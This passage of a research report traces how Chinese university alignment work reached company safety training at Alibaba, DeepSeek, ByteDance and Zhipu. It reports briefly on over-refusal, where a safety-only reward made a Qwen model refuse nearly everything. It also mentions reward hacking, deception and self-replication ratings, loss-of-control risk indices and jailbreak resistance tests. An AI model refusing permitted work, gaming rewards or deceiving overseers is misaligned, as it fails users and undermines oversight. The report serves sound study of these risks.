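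This is better evidence for a company than the Safe RLHF experiments because the base model was about ten times larger than Alpaca-7B and already refused many harmful requests. It is also better because the researchers checked for needless refusals and loss of ability. They found fewer refusals and an average gain of 13.45% on seven general tests.

However, the tests were not fully independent of the training. The laboratory helped create MM-SafetyBench, and the researchers chose the risk categories in their training data to be consistent with the tests. The laboratory also developed FLAMES, on which the model's score rose from 39.1% to 65.3%. On a separate test of moral reasoning, the model improved on two parts and fell from 75.7% to 70.9% on the third.

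The researchers also tried steering the finished model while it wrote. At each step the model proposed four continuations, and small scoring models chose among them based on safety, values and knowledge, with more weight on safety when the request looked dangerous. The safety score on 1,000 prompts, as measured by the laboratory's own verifier, rose from 77.1 to 93.8. The gain for factual knowledge was much smaller.

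### Training methods and companies

Some of SafeWork-R1's main components came from companies. Alibaba supplied the base model. The researchers used DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm to train the values verifier and, in the third stage, to train on the safety data. They also applied their training to a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had been trained on the larger model's answers.

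Evidence of movement in the other direction would be a company report describing either a conditional reward model, which follows different instructions, or SafeWork-R1's sequence of stages and verifiers. Zhipu's ChatGLM-RLHF paper and Baichuan's 2024 report describe other designs. Zhipu's paper appeared a month after the InternLM2 report, too soon for the comparison to mean much, but Baichuan's appeared seven months after it. Both predate SafeWork-R1. They are therefore weak evidence against early adoption of the conditional reward model, and they do not settle whether Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek adopted either method.

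SafeWork-R1's approach would be easier for a company to adopt in practice than Safe RLHF. The researchers built software that can run this kind of training on thousands of chips, and repeated the process on models from different families. Companies that already train reasoning models could add a safety verifier to their existing system without changing much else.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework covers severe dangers, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and the decision whether to release a model. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings. Assessors judge where a model stands against these lines by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities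 would make the harm possible.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the first version to 18 models. Six were from Alibaba, two were from DeepSeek, and the rest were American or French.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception; self-replication | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
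| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, so the results are of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. Zhipu's 2026 claims about its models' hacking ability suggest the finding on cyberattacks is out of date. The researchers had already noticed that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. Their update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and tested defences, including a system in which attacking and defending models find and repair flaws.

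These evaluations measured company models, but the laboratory could download the open ones without any company's help. The clearest sign of a company using the framework comes from Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. It adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and adapts the rest of the framework to models that anyone can download.

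| Zone | 2025 framework | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine use with monitoring | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled use | Staged or restricted release |
| Red | Suspend development or use | Suspend release |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who its users are, filter requests and withdraw the model, but it loses those controls once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and to judge the open model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do after further training.

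Once a model's weights are released, safety training is the main protection that remains, and an attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data as one of the most durable defences. A company that followed them would put more effort into pre-training, a stage that neither Safe RLHF nor SafeWork-R1 addresses.

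None of the listed contributors comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's ideas reached Zhipu through Concordia AI, which worked on both documents. Zhipu took from these ideas a way to decide on releases. The document is guidance for developers in general, so it does not bind Zhipu as the safety framework the company promised in Seoul would have. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but do not claim that the laboratory's framework led to it.

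### Influence through standards

The laboratory also works with companies in the bodies that write China's AI standards. The *Chinese AISI Counterparts* study found that it led two groups by late 2024.

| Group | Who leads it | Company members |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Evaluations Working Group, under the China Cyberspace Security Association | The laboratory | Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, China Telecom, Huawei, SenseTime, Tencent, 360 |
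| Large Model Thematic Group, part of the national AI standards system | Qiao Yu, the laboratory's assistant director | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, China Mobile, Huawei, iFlytek, 360 |

ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Baichuan do not appear in either list. The older and larger technology companies therefore had a more direct connection to the laboratory's standards work than some of the developers best known for their chat models, although the Large Model Thematic Group deals mainly with matters other than safety. Companies could also influence the laboratory, since they sit in these groups and help with the drafting. For example, a SenseTime subsidiary helped the laboratory and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security draft a guide to safety tests for models that handle images.

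TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee whose AI safety working group Zhou chairs, has more authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it is responsible for many of China's technical AI standards and sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. As chair, Zhou has a say over what the working group discusses, but the committee's documents have many authors. For example, experts from government-linked technical bodies and research laboratories contributed to its AI Safety Governance Framework, so it would be hard to credit a particular rule to Zhou.

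A more concrete link may be the safety assessment that a TC260 standard from February 2024 requires of companies offering generative AI services. In a 2024 talk, Qiao listed a document on the process for such assessments among the standards work of the laboratory's group. The IAPS researchers could find no description of it online but thought it might be a companion to the TC260 standard. If so, the laboratory has helped decide how companies check their safety training, whatever training methods they use.

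## What Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance disclose about their safety training

Unlike Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance did not grow out of a university laboratory. Any influence Chinese alignment groups had on their safety training had to pass between separate organisations, and the companies' own documents are the obvious place to look for it. Alibaba has published the most. DeepSeek has written more about its safety tests and filters than about its safety training. For ByteDance, the best evidence comes from job advertisements and press reports of two reorganisations in 2026.

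### Alibaba's test of Chinese values

In July 2023, *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a test of how well chat models follow Chinese values. Thirteen of the 14 authors worked at Alibaba and one at Beijing Jiaotong University. They credited Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua for their list of risks, which they took from a safety assessment the group had published three months earlier and extended to ten scenarios.

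The Tsinghua group had asked OpenAI's InstructGPT whether each answer was safe. Xu and colleagues doubted that the model had enough knowledge of Chinese culture and policy, so they had three trained annotators judge each answer and took the majority view.

The crowdworkers' first prompts were too easy for the models, so the researchers put an early version of ChatPLUG, an Alibaba chatbot, into a messaging app and told the workers to try to get unsafe answers from it. The researchers kept only questions that had drawn one and ended up with 1,300.

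Another 800 questions tested responsibility, by which Xu and colleagues mean that an answer should guide and support the user as well as avoid harm. One example asks whether children of divorced parents are more prone to depression. It is safe to answer that they may be and advise counselling, but Xu and colleagues prefer an answer that explains that divorce does not itself cause depression and encourages parents to keep a normal relationship with the child. Eight specialists in fields such as law and psychology wrote 100 questions each for a project named "100 Bottles of Poison for AI", then marked ChatPLUG's answers out of ten. The overall average was 6.5. Averages by field ranged from 8.7 in environmental science to 2.2 in social science, where the expert gave a 1 whenever she found any fault.

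The researchers also turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions with one good and one bad answer. The results differ sharply from those of the written test.

| Model | Developer | Written answers judged safe | Safe option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B | Cui and others | 95.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| MOSS | Fudan | 88.9% | 38.1% |
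| Ziya-LLaMA-13B | IDEA | 77.8% | 89.3% |

Ziya usually recognised the safe option but still offered suggestions when a user asked for help with something illegal.

CValues shows that Alibaba staff built on Tsinghua's safety work. It provides much less evidence about the training of Qwen, Alibaba's main family of models, because its experiments used an older chatbot. The team also released 145,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer, which is a format that suits reward-model training. The release does not prove that the Qwen team trained on them.

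Alibaba's reports on Qwen suggest that its safety training draws on American methods. The 2023 report describes ordinary RLHF, with extra labelled examples on violence, bias and pornography. For Qwen2, in 2024, the team wrote principles on safety and values and had a model produce some answers that followed them and others that broke them. The team calls this constitutional feedback and cites Anthropic, which introduced the idea in 2022.

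### Testing on BeaverTails and training on it

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model, a separate program that checks users' requests and a chat model's answers. One version judges a complete text. The other checks each token as the chat model writes it, so a service can stop a reply partway through, much as Labenz saw Chinese chat apps do.

Most guard models sort text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable safety policies differ. A company can treat such cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Because few training examples carried the label, the team created more. It split its data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples, which made it permissive, and one with extra unsafe examples, which made it severe. Both then judged the other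 half of the data, and where they disagreed, the team labelled the example controversial. (At one point the Qwen team gives the two mixtures the other way round, but that contradicts its own finding that extra safe examples make a filter more lenient.)

The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. People labelled some of them, and Alibaba's own models labelled others by majority vote. The team collected example requests for each category of harm and had language models write more, following Self-Instruct, a method from American researchers. It paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the filter would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The team generated harmful answers with Qwen models that had not yet had safety training, because chat models trained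 for safety rarely write them.

BeaverTails, the Peking University data set, appears several times in this work, always as test material:

- The team measured how well the filter classified BeaverTails answers, in English and in a Chinese translation.
- It gave BeaverTails prompts to reasoning models and had people label the resulting thinking and answers, which made a new test.
- It drew unsafe answers from BeaverTails to check whether the filter named the right category of harm.

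The Qwen team also tested its filter on the later Peking University data, which it calls SafeRLHF. A filter learns a data set's definitions of harm by training on it, but testing does not change the filter. The team does not list BeaverTails as training data, but it might have used some, because it does not name the sources of its starting examples or its human-labelled examples.

The F1 scores make heavy use unlikely. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the filter catches. A perfect filter scores 100.

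| Filter | Developer | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | Chinese political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Meta | 67.9 | 45.2 | 28.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 84.4 | 64.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Alibaba | 86.6 | 70.5 | 90.4 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score of 70.5 on SafeRLHF is the best in the table, but lower than one would expect from a filter that had learned Peking University's rules. The Peking team's filter classified the team's own data with 93% accuracy, though accuracy and F1 are different measures.

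The choice of tests also has an American source. The Qwen team states that for English it generally followed the settings of WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Those settings already included Peking University's BeaverTails and SafeRLHF datasets, so the data seem to have reached this Alibaba project through an American paper. Peking University still had an influence, since the Seattle laboratory thought its data worth using, but this required no contact between the university and Alibaba.

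The last column comes from Alibaba's own set of 4,038 answers on politically sensitive topics, half of them harmful by the company's definition. Nearly all the foreign filters failed on this set. Alibaba had to write its own definitions and gather its own data for this part of safety.

### Penalising unsafe answers and refusals

The Qwen team also used the filter to train a chat model, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. The simplest version gave an answer a reward of 1 if the filter judged both the model's thinking and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The model soon refused almost everything. The second version added H, a score for helpfulness from another model:

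- reward = min(−10, H) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe
- reward = min(−5, H) if the answer is a refusal
- reward = H in all other cases

In an invented example, a model can answer a harmful request in three ways. Full instructions score 6 for helpfulness, a flat refusal scores −1, and an explanation of the dangers with a lawful alternative scores 2. The rewards are −10, −5 and 2 respectively, so training favours the third answer. The reward for an unsafe answer can't exceed −10, however helpful the answer is.

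Alibaba's rule, like Safe RLHF, treats helpfulness and harm separately, but it applies to every answer rather than to an average, and its penalties are fixed. An engineer could have written it without knowing the Peking paper.

The link to another Chinese university, Fudan, is firmer. The helpfulness score came from a version of WorldPM trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data. Alibaba staff developed WorldPM with Fudan's natural language processing researchers, so Fudan's work on reward models reached an Alibaba safety experiment, although it was used to measure helpfulness, not harm.

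The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, another data set from the Allen Institute for AI. The model answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. Zhipu had similarly dropped prompts that offered little to learn from. The table gives results with the model's thinking mode off.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Safe answers, judged by a larger Qwen model | Refusals | Wins on ArenaHard |
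|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Reward for safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Combined reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The combined reward made the model much safer and slightly more useful in conversation, but slightly worse on mathematics and knowledge tests. The two judges gave different safety ratings, and the larger Qwen model still rated about one answer in seven unsafe. The team did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge because the chat model had been trained to score well on it.

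All the training prompts were harmful, so the second rule punished the model for refusing even those. Alibaba researchers pursued the same aim in another 2025 project, *Oyster-I*. They argue that many risky questions come from people in distress, such as someone thinking of self-harm, and that a flat refusal fails these people, so they train the model to guide them towards help. The idea is too common to trace to one laboratory, since the annotation guide for BeaverTails had also ranked advice above a bare refusal, and Alibaba's own responsibility test in CValues had in effect done the same.

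The Qwen team presents Qwen3-4B's training as an example of what the filter can do, not as its method for training commercial models. Alibaba may or may not have trained its flagship models in a similar way.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and a fuller account in *Nature* that September added training details and a safety report. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the company used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and included 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness. This is not evidence that DeepSeek drew on Safe RLHF in particular, because Llama 2 also scored helpfulness and safety separately, and DeepSeek does not describe a limit on harm like the one Safe RLHF sets.

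The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the company's own filters and compares the model with others on six public tests: SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ, Anthropic's red-team prompts, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. It also covers an in-house test with its own list of risks, a check across languages, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. None of the six public tests comes from the Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai or Fudan groups, though all four had published safety tests or data by then.

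In DeepSeek's official service, a program checks conversations against a list of keywords, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews any that match for risk. The company reports R1's results with and without this system and rates the safety of R1 without it as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o. The unfiltered comparison puts R1 at a disadvantage, because the results for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. It is also more useful to people who download R1, because they don't get DeepSeek's filters.

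The evaluation appendix in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the V4 model with its predecessor on search questions and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese writing. The acknowledgements thank testers for comments on the model's capabilities. Neither concerns harmful requests. Concordia AI lists DeepSeek's efforts against "agentic reward hacking" among the topics of its brief of 15 October 2026. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, is an alignment problem, but solving it does not teach a model what to refuse.

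DeepSeek describes its own filtering system and safety testing that follows international practice, and it credits little of either to Chinese alignment laboratories. Some of its staff may have trained at those laboratories, but only their career histories could show this.

### What the regulator requires

Chinese internet companies have long used keyword lists, and regulators now require them for chatbots. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They ban content that, among other things, undermines state power, promotes terrorism or discriminates, and they require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

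The Interim Measures require a company that labels data to write clear rules for its labellers, train them and check samples of their work. They also require a company that finds illegal output to stop it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Engineers who do safety fine-tuning in China are therefore partly carrying out a legal duty, regardless of what they learned at university.

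The measures left the details to TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. In February 2024 it published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. The document also sets minimum sizes and pass marks for companies' tests.

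| What the company needs | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | n/a |
| Questions to test the model's output | 2,000 | 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

To check refusals, assessors take at least 300 questions from a bank the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank it should answer. With 300 from each, the model may answer no more than 15 from the first bank and refuse no more than 15 from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot avoid every political subject.

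These requirements settle many of the decisions that make safety training difficult. They also gave Alibaba, Baichuan and Zhipu the same reasons to test for discrimination, privacy and political content, whether or not their engineers had read Tsinghua's research.

They are somewhat at odds with the Qwen experiment, which taught a model to avoid refusing. A company can reconcile the two by training the model to answer most difficult questions constructively and using a filter for the forbidden topics. This would also suit a company that sells abroad, because it could change the filter without retraining the model.

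In April 2025 the government published a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, which took effect that November and keeps the committee's general approach. It was part of China's first set of national AI security standards, which, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, focus on current harms and leave out emerging frontier risks. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI incidents went slightly further, counting a model's sharing of hacking or data-theft techniques as a content security incident, according to the same newsletter.

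The rules are less demanding on the most severe dangers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who says that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reporting to the government. Regulation can therefore account for a company's skill at training models to refuse political or pornographic requests, but much less for any skill at preventing them from helping with a biological weapon.

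### Moderators, labellers and ByteDance's data unit

Before chatbots, Chinese platforms employed large numbers of people to decide what users could post. At ByteDance, this work overlapped with labelling data for AI. According to Znews' *Sếp lớn ở TikTok mất vị trí*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, the company set up a content-quality team in 2017 that moderated more than ten apps, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The same team, under the same head, also labelled data, and it later looked for outside suppliers to label medical, legal and educational material for AI development.

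A moderator with years of experience applying rules on banned content can apply similar rules to a chatbot's answers, while engineers train the reward model.

In August 2026 TechNode reported that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Douyin and as Seed, its model research organisation. Its head, Wang Yinglei, had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. (The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", and English reports use both.)

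The department's name suggests more safety work than the reporting describes. In *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, Cheng traces the department to a data team of about 100 people formed in 2023, which included engineers, buyers, and security and compliance staff. The team first served TikTok and the overseas version of ByteDance's chatbot, then took on buying and checking data for Seed. ByteDance later merged it with other data groups into an organisation of around 1,000 people. The organisation's main task is to supply data for all the company's models, which includes setting standards and buying, generating, cleaning and evaluating the data.

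Cheng does not describe any safety training. The evidence for a link between moderation and Seed's safety fine-tuning is Wang's background, the presence of compliance staff and the fact that whoever sets standards for training data also influences what the model learns to refuse. This is suggestive, but Wang may have been made head because his livestreaming business had been one of TikTok's largest sources of revenue.

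ByteDance's job advertisements are more direct. One is for the team that handles Seed's global data, and the duties include following AI safety research in universities and industry and designing safety evaluations. For its *Model Safety Analyst* job, ByteDance accepts degrees in journalism, law, international relations, regional studies or computer science. Another advertisement lists work in AI safety, risk management or "Trust & Safety", the industry's term for moderation and user protection, as a preferred qualification. At least some of the people who define and measure safe behaviour at ByteDance therefore need not have come from a machine-learning laboratory, Chinese or foreign. The advertisements cover evaluation and data, not the design of training algorithms, and the people ByteDance hired may differ from those it was willing to hire.

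Data staff also move between companies. Cheng reports that Tencent recruited from ByteDance's data teams and offered some people triple their previous pay. Large companies try to secure exclusive use of key people at their data suppliers. Labelling rules and knowledge of what goes wrong could easily spread this way without anyone citing a paper.

ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told Seed staff in late July 2026 that the company would "firmly reject distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation can copy the other model's tendency to refuse certain requests along with its abilities, so a company that avoids it has to produce more of its own safety data.

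### ByteDance's alignment department

In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed also set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department will write rules for model behaviour, build safety evaluations, carry out alignment training and monitor risks. Its priorities include the risks of AI agents and the danger that a model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

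Press reports of the change contain the clearest public statement of where safety work had been until then. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, citing the Shanghai outlet The Paper, reports that Chinese model developers had mostly kept safety and alignment within their general compliance systems, and that Seed was the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate department. The claim to be first may come from ByteDance, which it flatters. The rest fits the other evidence, including the rules and the advertisements, and strengthens the case that compliance staff shaped safety training at least as much as alignment researchers did.

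Seed's Responsible AI team is moving into the new department, together with part of the team that works on chat models. Researchers in the United States did the Responsible AI team's earlier safety work, so the department may begin with a good deal of American experience, though the reports do not say where its members now work.

ByteDance Seed has also advertised on its website for "10 top researchers worldwide". The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and that Seed promises the team computing power comparable to that of its model developers. The search in California suggests that the company does not expect to fill even ten such posts from Chinese laboratories alone.

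ByteDance's Seed intends to work with universities and research institutions and to use the results in training, evaluation and deployment, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. Fudan's 2023 paper on RLHF is the precedent, though it left unclear whether ByteDance used the method. If Seed publishes joint work and names the models concerned, it will be easier to trace research from university to product than it has been so far.

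### Tests of released models

Anyone can test an open model, so safety test scores are more common than accounts of how companies trained their models for safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models in 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It tested for faults, such as broken code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software.

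| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

AI Safety in China also reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts when they described the code they wanted in words, and that 9.5% of the output could do harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against advanced attacks, and resisted in 53.7% of cases when asked to rewrite existing code for malicious ends. These poor results, from companies that all run some form of safety training, suggest that training against offensive or illegal text does not automatically carry over to code.

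CAICT's own account offers a reason. Its researchers found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intent. A developer preparing for the Chinese tests would therefore have been poorly prepared for the foreign ones. Concordia AI reports that the second version of CAICT's benchmark, from February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

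Companies take an active part in this testing. According to ChinAI, CAICT works with an industry alliance, invites developers to register their models and issues certificates afterwards. With Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, it examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. Peking University researchers also found that a harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree sent R1 into reasoning it could not end. In this case the university did inform a company about its model, but as an outside tester reporting a technical flaw.

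Concordia AI runs a separate monitor of frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices reflect both a model's capabilities and its resistance to misuse, so a model can score as riskier even if its safety training stays the same or improves. New tests in the second version may also account for part of the rise.

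Neither set of results can show who trained the engineers. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so readers cannot compare the three companies, and two DeepSeek models would be too few for a comparison anyway. Even if the results were named, and every GLM model had a low-risk rating and both DeepSeek models a high-risk one, that would not show that Zhipu's ties to Tsinghua made the difference. The models also differ in size, release date and training data, and in how readily each company lets a coding assistant discuss hacking. Programmers who test their own systems need such help and will switch to a rival that provides it. A manager with no background in alignment can decide how much of it to allow, and that decision could change a refusal rate more than the education of the engineers who carry it out.

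## Where the groups' members went, and where company safety authors trained

Company papers seldom list the engineers' teachers, but many researchers publish their career histories on homepages and in institutional biographies, and author lists give affiliations and co-authors. These records can be used to trace people who wrote the Peking University papers to their later posts, and people who wrote company safety papers back to their degrees.

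The records of where group members went and where company authors trained are both far from complete, so individual cases are more informative than percentages. Three of 15 Peking University authors have a documented post dated after their papers. Two company papers list 54 authors, of whom four have a known doctorate, and all four are Tsinghua professors.

### Fifteen authors from Peking University

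BeaverTails has ten authors, Safe RLHF has eight and Aligner has nine, and all of them gave Peking University as their affiliation. Some worked on more than one paper, so they total 15 people. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan and Yaodong Yang worked on all three. Dai signed Safe RLHF as Josef Dai, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists both names on one author page.

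| Last documented position | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 3 | Ji (2025), Yang (2024–2025), Pan (undated profile) |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 | Dai (April 2025) |
| Undergraduate at Peking University, later post unknown | 1 | Boyuan Chen |
| Chinese company, start-up or institution abroad | 0 | |
| Later career not checked | 10 | Ce Bian, Donghai Hong, Mickel Liu, Hantao Lou, Tianyi Qiu, Ruiyang Sun, Yizhou Wang, Xinbo Xu, Borong Zhang, Chi Zhang |

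The zero in the table does not mean that nobody joined a company. Any of the ten unchecked authors may have a public page that shows a job at Alibaba or a doctorate in California, and Pan and Chen may have moved since they last updated their pages. The share could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how many of the 12 people without a dated later post now work for Chinese companies.

The authors' career stage could also explain why no company job has turned up. An early version of lead author Jiaming Ji's homepage describes him as a first-year doctoral student in early 2024. He probably enrolled around September 2023, after the team had published BeaverTails, and a four-year doctorate would end in 2027. Chen seems to have been at an earlier stage. He used a student address on the BeaverTails paper, and a site that appears to be his has the heading *Undergraduate Research Overview*.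 Students at this stage can help a company with a model, but few would have taken a permanent job by late 2026.

### Jiaming Ji

Ji has the best-documented career of the group's younger members. On a later copy of his homepage, *Jiaming Ji*, where the latest news is from July 2025, he describes himself as a doctoral student at Peking University under Yaodong Yang and a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) under Yike Guo. He lists no job at a Chinese company, but he does list contributions to Baichuan 2, the Pengcheng model, Hong Kong's HKGAI-V1 and MedGuide, a model that helps hospital staff decide which emergency patients to treat first.

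HKGAI, a centre led by HKUST, adapted Aligner for its V1 model, but its technical paper lists four authors, none with a Peking University affiliation. Ji, one of Aligner's two joint first authors, visited HKUST, which is a plausible route for the method to have reached the centre, alongside the published paper. He does not date the visit or describe what he did on the model, so this route is still unconfirmed.

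He also reports having worked on Pengcheng, which gives a little more support to Yang's claim to have led alignment for that model. The two men are on the same team, so his account is not independent confirmation.

Ji's work before his doctorate complicates the idea that he learned his trade in Yang's group. He did research with Gang Pan at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, on brain-computer interfaces and on computing that imitates the brain. (Gang Pan and Xuehai Pan are different people.) The publication database dblp's *Jiaming Ji* shows that he was also working on constrained reinforcement learning, the field that supplied Safe RLHF's limit on harm:

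- In February 2022, Ji, Dai and Gang Pan were among the authors of a preprint on a constrained-learning algorithm. Yaodong Yang was not.
- In September 2022, a paper by many of the same people on the same line of work did include Yang, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- In 2023, Dai, Ji and Gang Pan published another constrained-learning method, again without Yang.

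At least two of the people behind Safe RLHF had therefore first worked on its central technique with a Zhejiang researcher. Counting only the best-known alignment groups would miss Zhejiang's part in their training. These shared papers are the only evidence of Dai's connection to Zhejiang, so he may have worked with the group without studying there.

By the definitions used for researchers, Ji counts as home-trained if his earlier degrees, which he does not name on the page, were also from the mainland. His stay in Hong Kong is a visit during his Peking University doctorate, so it does not make him a returnee. Foreign researchers still have some influence on his work. Apple chose him for its scholarship programme for AI researchers in 2025, and he names two mentors there. He also lists a 2024 doctoral award named after Tencent. Neither of these company ties involves a job or work on a company's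 chat model.

### The authors who worked on Baichuan 2

Baichuan 2, a company's technical report, has seven Peking University authors, all of whom are among the 15 people behind the university's best-known safety papers. Four of the seven have some later record.

Two of the four, Dai and Yang, have documented posts at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025) lists Dai as a researcher at the academy's LLM Safety Center. According to the Berggruen Institute, Yang is the academy's chief scientist for large language model safety and a professor at Peking University. Dai had therefore gone to work where an earlier co-author leads the safety research. The two were still publishing together in 2026, including a paper that tests whether AI agents choose tools with more powers than a task needs.

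Xuehai Pan describes himself on GitHub as a doctoral student at Peking University and displays Safe RLHF first among his projects. A biography on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, adds that he earned bachelor's degrees there in physics and computer science. He is the clearest example of a home-trained researcher in the sample. He is also interested in distributed computing, or spreading work over many machines. Companies need that skill for any large training run, so an employer might hire someone like Pan for reasons unrelated to safety.

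Ji and Yang were still at Peking University when they last described their positions. None of the four has a documented job at Baichuan, which suggests that the company got their help on one project without hiring them. The careers of Borong Zhang, Mickel Liu and Ruiyang Sun could still show otherwise.

The two sides kept working together for a time. Dong Yan, a company-side author of Baichuan 2, shares a name with a co-author of a February 2024 paper on reward models by Ji, Dai, Pan, Qiu and Yang. Weipeng Chen, another Baichuan 2 author, shares a name with a co-author of the university team's *Align Anything*, on training models that handle several kinds of media. If these are the same people, Baichuan staff and the Peking group learned from each other without anyone changing employer. Engineers who stayed at the company could have carried the group's methods into later models, but Baichuan's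 2024 alignment report describes a different design.

The author list of Yang and colleagues' paper differs between versions. The version that names the seven academics in a footnote includes Yaodong Yang but not Ce Bian, a BeaverTails author, while the dblp record includes Bian but not Yang. Both lists have 55 names, so Yang, a professor, replaced Bian, a less senior contributor, or the reverse. Only the first list gives the Peking group a senior figure on the project.

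### Ties to Alibaba, Zhipu and other companies

None of the 15 is known to have moved to Alibaba or Zhipu. This is weak evidence that none did, because most of their careers have not been checked and nobody has searched those companies' staff for former members of the group.

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* credits 43 people. None of them is among the 15, or among the four other people credited on *OmniSafe* and *Safety-Gymnasium*, the group's constrained-learning projects. None of these 19 people appears on Zhipu's ChatGLM-RLHF paper either, but that paper came out in April 2024, when Ji was in his first year as a doctoral student. The Alibaba comparison is more useful because the report dates from late 2025. Members of the Peking group are therefore unlikely to have built Alibaba's safety filter, although they could work on its chat models or in another department.

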